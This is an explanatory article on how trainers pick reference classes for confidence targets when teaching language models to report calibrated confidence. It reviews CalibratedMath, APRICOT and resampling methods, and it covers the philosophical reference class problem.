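# Choosing reference classes for confidence targets when training AI self-reports

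## What is a confidence target, and when is only group accuracy known?

A language model can state how likely its answer is to be right, for instance "Canberra, 95%". This number is a self-report, a statement the model makes about itself, and developers can train it like any other output. They show the model many of its own answers, each paired with the confidence it should have stated (the confidence target), and adjust the model until it produces fitting numbers for new answers. Choosing the targets is hard because a trainer can't observe the probability that one particular answer is correct. A trainer can only observe how often the model is right over some collection of answers, and every answer belongs to many collections.

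When a model correctly answers "What is 10 × 10?" with "100", a trainer must choose a confidence target, which is the confidence the model should have stated. The trainer could choose 100% because the answer was right, or use the model's accuracy on two-digit multiplication in general, which might be 30%. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used the second method in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, when they trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on a suite of arithmetic tasks called CalibratedMath. They acknowledged as a drawback that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

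A *confidence target* is the number that the trainer writes down for one example and trains the model to state as its confidence. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the phrase differently, to mean a certainty threshold given to the model in the test instructions.) Suppose the model gets 30% of two-digit multiplications right, 97% of multiplications by ten, and 60% of all arithmetic questions. All three figures are correct, but each gives a different target for the answer to 37 × 10, which belongs to all three groups. An answer's *reference class*, or group, is the set of examples whose accuracy is used as its probability of being correct. Philosophers still dispute whether a single case has one correct reference class, or any probability of its own.

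Getting these numbers right matters because leading models still often answer when they do not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions to measure this, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. Models are instructed to abstain unless they are confident. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, whether wrong, partly correct or withheld. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate means it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. Carbon and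 Opus 5.5 have almost the same overall score on the firm's index, which suggests that the gap in their hallucination rates comes much more from how their developers trained them than from general ability.

### Measuring a stated confidence

A model is *calibrated* if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. If it states 70% confidence in each of ten answers, about seven should be right. Some current models are overconfident and others are underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an OpenAI model that stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude models were right more often than their stated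 confidence implied.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 100 answers and gets 80 right, then states 60% on another 100 and gets 65 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and their average, the ECE, is 0.075. ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are binned, so small differences between papers mean little. Lin and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, while *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) divides the confidence scale into ten equal intervals.

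A model can also easily get a low ECE with confidence scores that carry no information about individual answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model which states its overall accuracy on every question has an ECE of zero, even though its right and wrong answers get the same confidence. The same problem arises within a group when the confidence target is the group's accuracy, because every answer in the group gets the same target.

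The *Brier score* is sensitive to the difference. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A correct answer given with 50% confidence contributes $(1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it states 60% every time, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.24. If it states 100% on the 60 right answers and 0% on the 40 wrong ones, both scores are zero.

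Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability of success for each. The mean stated probability was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103, with an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351. The ECE is almost exactly the difference between the two averages, which is expected if the model was overconfident at nearly every confidence level. Assigning 10.3% to every conjecture would have given a much better Brier score, about 0.09, but this requires knowing the group's accuracy. Some of the gap between stated probability and success rate probably comes from the selection, since a model that picks problems it expects to solve will also pick those where it has overestimated its chances.

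### Why the number has to come from an average

Some notation makes the problem exact. Let $x$ be an example, that is, a question put to the model under a given prompt and settings. Let $Y$ be the outcome, 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The *item probability* $\eta(x) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid x)$ is the supposed probability that the answer to this one question is correct. If the model states confidence $c$ on $x$, its expected Brier score there is

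$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-Y)^2\bigr] = \bigl(c-\eta(x)\bigr)^2 + \eta(x)\bigl(1-\eta(x)\bigr).$$

The second term does not depend on $c$. The first is zero when $c = \eta(x)$, so the item probability $\eta(x)$ would be the ideal confidence target if the trainer knew it.

One graded answer does not reveal $\eta(x)$. If $\eta(x) = 0.7$, the grade is 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. Once an answer has been graded, the confidence that would have earned the best Brier score on it is always 0% or 100%. Even on an easy question, a correct answer does not show that $\eta(x)$ is 1. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants of a task.

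So any target strictly between 0 and 1 comes from averaging over several outcomes. Write $T$ for the group the trainer averages over. The true group accuracy is the mean item probability of its members, $p_T = \mathbb{E}[\eta(x) \mid x \in T]$, and the trainer estimates it from $n$ graded answers:

$$\hat p_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

If the true accuracy is 30%, the standard error of this estimate is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 graded answers and 14.5 points with ten. Lin and colleagues used 100 questions for each type of arithmetic problem. Grading more answers reduces this error but not the difference between $p_T$ and $\eta(x)$. The estimate approaches 30% as the trainer grades more two-digit multiplications, even though the item probability of "10 × 10" may well be close to 1.

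Training can also skip the averaging and use each answer's raw grade, 1 or 0, as its label. Lin and colleagues did this in a variant of their experiment where GPT-3 gave the probability that its answer was true. With a suitable loss, the model can still learn to state confidences between 0% and 100%. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) explains why this holds for cross-entropy, a standard training loss. The loss is linear in the label, so random noise in an unbiased label does not change the best confidence. The averaging now happens during training. If the model cannot tell a set of examples apart, and 70% of them are labeled 1, it does best to state 70% on all of them. So there is still a group, made up of whatever examples the model treats alike.

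### Three data situations

Which groups a trainer can use depends on what the grading leaves behind.

The trainer has the least information in the *totals only* case, seeing scores for groups but no grades for single answers. This happens when an outside evaluator keeps the questions private and returns results by category. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version of the firm's factual test has 3,000 private questions and runs each once. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* breaks the results down by domain, such as law or health. A developer can see how its model did on law but not which legal questions it got wrong. The domain figures are net scores, correct answers minus incorrect ones, so even the group accuracy may take some work to recover. A net score of 20 could come from a model that got 60% right and 40% wrong, or from one that got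 20% right and abstained on the rest.

Private tests are becoming more common. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that 60% of its main index rested on private test sets or held-out answers, a majority for the first time. The main advantage of private tests is that a model cannot have memorised questions its developer never saw. But the trainer then has $\hat p_T$ only for the groups the evaluator chose, and cannot change those groups.

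With *one grade per answer*, the trainer has a grade for every answer but only one answer to each question. Artificial Analysis is in this position with the same benchmark, since it holds the grade for every response. So is a company whose experts have graded a log of real user questions, or a mathematician who has checked a long attempted proof and will not check ten more. The trainer still cannot determine $\eta(x)$ from a single grade, but can now choose how to group the answers, for example by topic, length, the model's stated confidence, or several of these together.

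Jackson and colleagues justify the single pass by noting that the overall score hardly moved when they repeated the test ten times on a sample of models. This is good evidence that the overall score is stable, but weak evidence that single answers are, because many of them could flip between runs without changing the total much. The automatic marks can also be wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked by hand every answer that automatic grading had marked as an error in a set of 100 trivia questions. After they corrected the answers wrongly marked as errors and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. A few such mistakes shift a group average only slightly, but a single one changes a target based on that answer alone from 1 to 0.

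The most informative case is *many samples per question*, where the trainer can ask the model the same question repeatedly and grade every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a simple version with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model answered each question ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target: 5% for none, 15% for one, and so on up to 90% for nine and 95% for ten. The target for "10 × 10" would presumably be 95%, and the model's trouble with 47 × 83 would not affect it.

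Resampling also involves choosing a reference class, which is the model's own repeated answers to one question under fixed conditions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) counts repeats separately for each combination of model, prompt, question and deployment setting. Another condition is the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) treats temperature as a choice the experimenter has to make, since it affects how spread out the samples are. At temperature zero the repeats are nearly identical, and the share correct falls back to 0 or 1.

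The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran small open models on the same 500 examples with several phrasings of each task. In sorting film reviews into positive and negative, Mistral-7B's accuracy differed by 50 percentage points between the best and worst phrasings, and Phi-4-mini's by about 8. Larger models may be steadier. Still, a target computed with one phrasing describes the model's accuracy with that phrasing, and users will word their prompts differently.

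The repeated answers also need to be graded against an answer key. Without one, a trainer can only count how often the model gives the same answer, and a model can repeat a mistake. Meyer and colleagues drew three further answers to each of their trivia questions and found that all three repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine mistakes and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Scoring by agreement alone would give those questions a target of 100%, when grading against a key would give them one near zero.

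## How have group accuracies been turned into training targets?

Training on group accuracies began with arithmetic, where questions are easy to sort by type. To build CalibratedMath, Lin and colleagues (2022) took 21 tasks, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, and split them into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"). A program writes the questions, so a trainer can generate as many as needed for any sub-task. Trivia questions have no such categories, so *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) used a clustering algorithm to group them. The models in both papers are long out of date, but later methods either adapt these group-accuracy targets or were designed as alternatives to them.

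### Sub-task accuracy as the label

For training, Lin and colleagues used 109 sub-tasks, mostly addition and subtraction, with some rounding and number sequences. They treated each one the same way:

1. Draw 100 random questions and record GPT-3's answer to each.
2. Grade the answers and compute the share correct, $\hat p_T$.
3. Write that share, rounded down to a whole percentage, as the confidence target for all 100 questions, including the ones GPT-3 got wrong.

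This gave them a little over 10,000 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a target such as "44%". They fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the target after reading the question and the answer. The answers stayed fixed, so training could change only the stated confidence. In a second version, the target was one of five words, each covering a 20-point range of accuracy. Arbitrary names ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan", "tom") worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest".

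Some of the targets look strange when compared with individual answers. GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to the nearest hundred, but its confidence target was 19%. It correctly answered that 7 less than 58 is 51, but the target was 44%. These are real cases of the "10 × 10 = 100" problem, which Lin and colleagues accepted because they expected the method to work well enough.

The mismatch did affect training, though. Suppose a sub-task has two questions and GPT-3 gets one of them right, so both targets are 50%. A model that states 100% on the right answer and 0% on the wrong one has a perfect Brier score, but it has a squared error of 0.25 against each target, and further training will push it towards 50%. Lin and colleagues saw this happen, as the Brier score on individual training answers eventually levelled off or got worse while the fit to the targets kept improving. They stopped training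 then, after about 2,700 examples, so their results come from a model that had only partly learned its targets. A trainer who has only totals could not use this stopping rule, because it needs a grade for every answer.

### Tests on new kinds of arithmetic

Lin and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on two sets of questions unlike the training set. "Multi-answer" has questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. "Multiply-divide" has questions on multiplication, division and related tasks, each with one correct answer. Multi-answer was much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy across sub-tasks was 65%, compared with 21% on the training set. Multiply-divide was somewhat harder than the training set.

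They compared the stated percentages with three alternatives. The *answer logit* is the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own answer when generating it, with no extra training. The *indirect logit* is the probability of the word "True" after the answer, once GPT-3 has trained on the raw grade of each answer. The *constant baseline* gives every question the same confidence, the one that scores best on the training set. Lower is better in every column:

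| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage (sub-task targets) | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer logit | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Indirect logit (raw grades) | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant baseline | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

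On Multi-answer, the model trained on sub-task accuracy did best by a wide margin. On Multiply-divide, it had the worst calibration error of the four methods, and its Brier score was worse than those of both logit methods and about the same as the constant baseline's.

The constant baseline's scores can be used to estimate how much of this comes from getting the average right. If GPT-3 answers a share $m$ of a test set correctly, a constant confidence $c$ has a Brier score of $m(1-m) + (c-m)^2$ and a calibration error of $|c-m|$. Solving for $m$ and $c$ gives an overall accuracy of about 26% on the training set, 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. Using each test set's overall accuracy as the confidence for every question in it would give Brier scores of 0.244 on Multi-answer and 0.146 on Multiply-divide. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than that on Multi-answer and slightly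 worse on Multiply-divide. So most of its lead over the constant baseline on Multi-answer could come from raising its average confidence on an easier set of questions, which the constant can't do, though it was still underconfident there.

The stated percentage and the indirect logit used the same questions and answers, but the first was trained on group accuracies and the second on raw grades. Each did better on one of the two test sets, and the methods differ in more than their labels. The first writes a percentage as text, while the second reads off a probability. Lin and colleagues could also stop training early on the percentages, using the rule described above, but had no equivalent for the indirect logit. They suspect that this is why the indirect logit did worse on Multi-answer.

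The choice of groups also limited which numbers the model could state. The fine-tuned GPT-3 seemed to produce a percentage only if that exact percentage had been a training target. When Lin and colleagues swapped the sets and trained on Multiply-divide, where few sub-tasks have an accuracy above 50%, the calibration error on Multi-answer rose to 0.407. They attributed this partly to the lack of high targets in training, since most Multi-answer questions required a high percentage.

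### Did GPT-3 only learn that big numbers are hard?

A model trained on sub-task accuracy might learn only a few rules about which questions look difficult. To check this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the same targets, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format.

Here the paper gives the fine-tuned model a Brier score of 0.290 and a calibration error of 0.240 on Multi-answer, and 0.127 and 0.106 on Multiply-divide. According to the appendix, these scores differ from those in the table above because they belong to the version that expresses confidence with one of five words, while the table shows the version that uses percentages. The difference is not small, and neither version is better on both test sets.

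The regression scored 0.297 and 0.312 on Multi-answer, and 0.177 and 0.185 on Multiply-divide. It did worse than the five-word model on all four measures, although their Brier scores on Multi-answer were nearly equal. Lin and colleagues conclude that such simple rules cannot fully explain their results, which seems right for the five-word model. The conclusion is less convincing for the percentage model, because its calibration error on Multiply-divide (0.190) was no better than the regression's.

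They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether GPT-3's answer to a question was correct. Its input was GPT-3's *embedding* of the question and answer, a list of numbers that represents the text. The probe scored 0.312 and 0.301 on Multi-answer, and 0.140 and 0.142 on Multiply-divide, so it beat the regression on Multiply-divide but did poorly on Multi-answer. In another test, they skipped fine-tuning and put 50 random training examples in the prompt, which can cover only a tiny part of the range of questions. GPT-3 was still almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues take both results as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already represented something related to its own accuracy, and that training mostly taught it to put this into words.

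### Clusters in place of categories

Ulmer and colleagues wanted targets for questions that nobody had sorted into categories. They also wanted a method that works when a model is available only through its text output, so they trained a second, smaller model to predict the confidence. The result is not strictly a self-report, but a trainer could use the same targets to fine-tune the answering model itself. They named the method APRICOT, for "auxiliary prediction of confidence targets". It works as follows:

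1. The answering model responds to about 12,000 training questions, and the trainer grades each answer.
2. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings lie close together.
3. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions, sorts the questions into clusters of at least three. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance.
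4. The share of correct answers in a cluster becomes the target for every question in it.
5. The smaller model, DeBERTaV3, reads a question and its answer and learns to predict the target.

The last step minimises the squared difference between the predicted confidence $\hat p_i$ and the accuracy of the cluster $C(i)$ that contains question $i$:

$$\Bigl(\hat p_i - \frac{1}{|C(i)|}\sum_{j \in C(i)} Y_j\Bigr)^2$$

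They ran this on two datasets, TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, and CoQA, where the model reads a passage and answers questions about it in a conversation. Some of the trivia clusters are very tight, such as one with three questions about the number of fluid ounces in a whole, half or quarter imperial pint. Others are looser, such as one that mixes the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* with IBM's Deep Blue and an Apple handheld. On average, questions in the same trivia cluster had an embedding similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.00 for random pairs.

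CoQA had a higher average similarity, 0.70, but its clusters make less sense as groups of equally hard questions. One contains "Did it succeed?", "did they succeed?" and "Was it successful?". Their difficulty presumably depends on the passage, which the wording barely reflects.

#### A question's own grade

The sum in the formula runs over the whole cluster, including question $i$ itself. With $n$ questions in the cluster, the target is

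$$\frac{1}{n}\,Y_i + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar Y_{-i},$$

where $\bar Y_{-i}$ is the accuracy on the other members. The same is true of CalibratedMath, but there $n$ is 100, and a question's own grade moves its target by only one percentage point. Most APRICOT clusters have three members, and in those the question's own grade makes up a third of the target. A correct answer in such a cluster can't get a target below 33%, and a wrong answer can't get one above 67%. These targets are therefore a compromise between group accuracy and the raw grade.

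In a group of three questions, the only possible targets are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Ulmer and colleagues found peaks at these values for one of their models, Vicuna v1.5, a small open model built on Meta's Llama 2. They take the variety of targets as a sign that the clusters separate topics on which the model does well from topics on which it does badly, but chance would produce much of the same variety. Vicuna was right on 58% of the trivia questions. Sorting such questions into random groups of three would make about 20% of the groups all correct and 7% all wrong. Three is clearly very small, and a later section discusses how small a group can be before this noise outweighs its benefits.

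#### Questions outside every cluster

HDBSCAN leaves isolated questions out of its clusters and labels them as noise. According to HDBSCAN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the setting that controls how much noise it finds defaults to the minimum cluster size, and lowering it leaves fewer points out. Ulmer and colleagues mention the unclustered questions only to explain that a chart of cluster sizes omits them, and never state what target they received. All noise points get the same label, so a program that averages accuracy by label would treat them as one large cluster and give them all the same target. They could instead be dropped from training. The choice could matter a great deal if there are many such questions, since they are the ones with no close neighbours.

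### Clustered targets against right-or-wrong targets

Ulmer and colleagues trained a second version of the small model on the raw grades, to predict whether each answer was right. They compared the two versions on answers from Vicuna and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Besides the Brier score and ECE, they report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

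| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Brier score: raw grade / cluster | ECE: raw grade / cluster | AUROC: raw grade / cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 58% | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.09 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 44% | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 85% | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.06 | 0.65 / 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 55% | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

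The clustered targets lowered ECE in all four cases and slightly lowered the Brier score. They helped much less with telling right answers from wrong ones. On CoQA the AUROC didn't change for either model, and the only sizeable gain was for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. The Brier score in that case was 0.12, which is only slightly better than the score of about 0.13 from stating 85% for every question.

The loss functions also differed, in a way that put the raw grades at a disadvantage. Ulmer and colleagues weighted the raw-grade loss so that right and wrong answers counted equally in total. This is common when one kind of label is rare, but it shifts the confidence that minimises the loss. For a question with item probability $\eta$ and a model with overall accuracy $a$, the best confidence becomes

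$$\frac{\eta(1-a)}{\eta(1-a) + (1-\eta)a}.$$

With $a = 0.85$, as for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the weights make 50% the ideal confidence for a question with an 85% chance of a correct answer. Some of the raw-grade version's calibration error may therefore come from the weights rather than the grades, but the weights can't account for all of it. For Vicuna on CoQA, they would move an average question only from 44% to 50%, and the ECE was 0.16. AUROC is a fairer comparison because the weights don't change the ideal ranking of the questions, and the two kinds of target mostly had similar AUROCs.

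The percentages a model stated when asked were sometimes better calibrated than either version. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's stated percentages had an ECE of only 0.01, but an AUROC of 0.63. On CoQA, their ECE was 0.25. Vicuna's stated percentages were poor on both datasets, with an AUROC close to 0.5.

### Predicting from the question alone

Ulmer and colleagues also trained the small model on clustered targets without showing it the answers. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.71 without the answers and 0.72 with them. In the other three cases, leaving out the answers lowered the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.12. The ECE stayed about the same in all four cases, at 0.03 to 0.07 without the answers. The researchers infer that the small model learns, at least in part, which types of question are hard for the answering model.

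It is a little surprising that the answer helped at all. If a target were purely the accuracy on *other* questions, the answer to this question could help predict it only by revealing something about the topic. The answer probably helped because each question's own grade is part of its target, so a visibly bad answer predicts a lower target. If so, removing the question's own grade from the average would remove much of what lets the small model judge individual answers.

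Later work has looked for the same kind of information inside the answering model. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained linear probes on a model's activations to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. Its baselines include classifiers given only an embedding of the question, like the question-only version of APRICOT but with raw grades as labels. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict their own accuracy, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy on test questions rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of the rise may come from a change in measurement, since the models stated their confidence in words before fine-tuning and a probe was used afterward.

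### How later methods define the group

*ConfTuner* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume, as category-level targets do, that all questions in a class are equally uncertain. This criticism applies most directly to CalibratedMath, but also to clusters that mix easy and hard questions. Ulmer's doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), which includes APRICOT, notes that clustering needs a good embedding model and many questions, and recommends raw grades when these are missing. It also cites a proof by Höltgen and Williamson that the calibration error of a nearest-neighbour predictor goes to zero with infinite data, but this result offers little assurance for clusters of three.

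Much of the work since then has shrunk the group to repeated answers to a single question. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the agreement among a model's sampled answers as the target, not their accuracy. It still has a clustering step for trivia, but in that step GPT-4.1 groups differently worded answers with the same meaning before they are counted.

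*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows how a reasonable-looking choice of questions can ruin the targets. The original plan for the ten-sample experiment with Gemma 3 4B was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct. That left almost only high targets, and the training failed because the model had no examples of low confidence. An unplanned follow-up raised the AUROC on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark absent from the training data, from 0.535 to 0.616, while a control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.523. But the improved model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 percentage points.

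Some methods still group many questions together, but by how the model performed rather than by topic. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) sorts the model's answers into bins by their calibrated confidence scores. The fine-tuning label is the bin, written out after the answer, so an answer about law and one about football share a label if their scores are close. The trainer must also decide whether to include wrong answers, which may help the model learn to state its confidence but also risk teaching it to give wrong answers.

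C3RL, a reinforcement-learning method used in the experiments of *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sorts questions into three categories by whether the model's attempts were all correct, partly correct or all incorrect. The reference signal for training depends on the category. Many reinforcement-learning setups skip questions on which every attempt gets the same grade, because these provide no signal for improving the answers. Skipping them with C3RL would remove the all-correct and all-incorrect categories, so the experiments kept the full dataset.

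*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar questions, as APRICOT does, but as input to a separate confidence model instead of as a way to set the training target. For each new question, the method finds the $k$ most similar questions that already have grades. It gives the confidence model those grades, their mean and spread, the questions' similarities to the new one, and other uncertainty scores. The training label is the grade of the individual answer. The confidence model can therefore learn from data how much weight to give accuracy on similar questions, whereas APRICOT's targets fix that weight in advance through the size of the cluster.

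## Why does a single answer have no one correct reference class?

Lin and colleagues grouped questions by type of arithmetic, and Ulmer and colleagues grouped them by meaning, but other groupings would have given them different targets. The English logician John Venn described the general difficulty in 1866. A single thing has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. They have proposed several rules for choosing a class, but none gives a single number for every case.

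### One man, three probabilities

In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used the example of a rodeo where most of the crowd got in without paying to ask what a court may conclude from statistics alone. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, gives a simple version in which the organisers sold 25 fares and 500 people are in the stands. Any one of them, say Alfred, then has a 95% chance of having failed to pay.

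Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, quote a harder version, also by Bolinger, in which 99% of the people at the rodeo failed to pay, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and about 33% of the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99, 0.1 or about 0.33, depending on the class, and there are no figures for other Canadian former boy scouts to help choose among them.

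A quiz question can also have several reference classes. Suppose a model gets 60% of all trivia questions right, 85% of astronomy questions, and 40% of questions whose answer is a number. "How many moons does Neptune have?" belongs to all three groups, so its confidence target could be 60%, 85% or 40%. A trainer could instead use the model's accuracy on astronomy questions with numerical answers, but can't compute it if the evaluator reports only separate totals for each topic and each format.

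A trainer who knows only a model's accuracy on astronomy questions and on numerical questions can infer almost nothing about its accuracy on questions that are both. Suppose a test has 200 astronomy questions and 200 numerical ones, with 20 questions in both groups, and the model scores 85% on astronomy and 40% on numerical questions. It could have got all 20 right or all 20 wrong. Even a trainer who knew the accuracy on those 20 could keep dividing them, for instance into questions about planets, or questions whose answer changes as astronomers find more moons.

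### Rules for choosing a class

In 1949, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rule excludes 0.99 for Alfred and 60% for the Neptune question, because both have narrower classes with reliable statistics. It also explains why 97% is a better target than 30% for a multiplication by ten.

The word "reliable" is essential to the rule because the narrowest class that contains an answer is that answer alone, and its accuracy is either 0 or 1. Thorn points out in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that if this trivial fact took priority, it would defeat every interesting inference from a frequency to a single case. The trainer therefore has to decide how much data makes a statistic reliable, because Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify an amount.

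The rule also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with boy scouts and Canadians, or astronomy and numerical questions. Reichenbach thought that one should then draw no conclusion and collect data on the overlap. Thorn disagrees and offers a formula. Draw one member from each class at random, and keep only the pairs where both have the property in question or both lack it. If the property has frequency $r_1$ in one class and $r_2$ in the other, the share of kept pairs that have it is

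$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)}.$$

In Thorn's example, 60% of the people in a building's south-facing apartments own a car, and 40% of the people on its third floor do. The formula gives a 50% chance that Robert, who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor, owns a car. It gives 79% for the Neptune question. It gives a 5% chance that Alfred failed to pay, which is lower than the figure for either of his classes.

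The formula treats 50% as neutral, so a class with a frequency of 50% leaves the other figure unchanged. This seems wrong when we also know the overall rate. If a model gets 60% of all trivia questions right but only 50% on one topic, it is weak on that topic, and the target should go down. We can correct for this by assuming that topic and format are independent given whether the answer is right. We then multiply the odds for the two classes and divide by the overall odds, which gives the Neptune question 72% instead of 79%. But we can't tell from the totals whether the assumption holds, so 72% and 79% are both just additional candidates for the target.

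#### Classes that nobody can usefully divide

Wesley Salmon wanted reference classes to be *objectively homogeneous*, meaning that no further division would change the probability. Two-digit multiplication is not homogeneous, because accuracy is much higher on multiplications by ten. If an answer belonged to a homogeneous class, accuracy on that class would be an ideal target, since no finer sorting could improve on it.

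Roth and Tolbert object that the condition covers every possible division, so nobody can use finite data to find a class that meets it, or even to verify one. A trainer who runs independent tests on 20 irrelevant properties, at the usual 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to matter. The trainer can also easily miss a real difference. Suppose accuracy is 75% in one half of a group and 65% in the other. With 50 graded answers from each half, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, almost as large as the difference.

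Requiring a reference class to be homogeneous can also lead back to the single case. At temperature zero, a model's repeated answers barely vary, so the only homogeneous classes are those where it is always right or always wrong.

#### Specific against precise

Henry Kyburg addressed the trade-off between narrow classes and good statistics by working with intervals. Two intervals conflict if neither lies inside the other, and Kyburg then uses the one from the more specific class. If one lies inside the other, he uses the tighter interval, even if it comes from a broader class. This handles the class that contains only one answer. We know only that its accuracy lies between 0 and 1, and that interval contains every other interval, so it never conflicts with any of them.

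The weak point is that the choice of reference class can depend on the confidence level. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 two-digit multiplications right, and 6 of 10 multiplications by eleven. Standard 95% intervals run from 27% to 33% for the broad class and from 31% to 83% for the narrow one. These conflict because neither contains the other, so the trainer should use the narrow class. At the 99% level, the intervals are 26% to 34% and 25% to 87%. The broad class's interval now lies inside the other, so the trainer should use the broad class. Raising the confidence level has therefore changed the class and made the resulting interval much narrower, 8 percentage points wide instead of 52.

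If two classes conflict and neither is more specific, Kyburg's approach gives an interval that covers both, such as 40% to 85% for the Neptune question. The interval accurately describes the evidence, but a trainer needs a single number. The legal scholar Edward Cheng has proposed treating the choice of class as a problem of statistical model selection, which at least makes the drawback of narrow classes explicit.

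### A problem for every theory of probability

All these rules start from frequencies, so one might blame *frequentism*, the view that probabilities are frequencies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of every other major interpretation have the same problem:

- The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so the answer depends on how one lists them. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of two coins. One can list three outcomes (no heads, one head, two heads) or four (by taking the order into account), and two heads then has a probability of 1/3 or 1/4.
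- The logical interpretation measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, so it depends on which evidence one includes.
- The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on how one describes the set-up.
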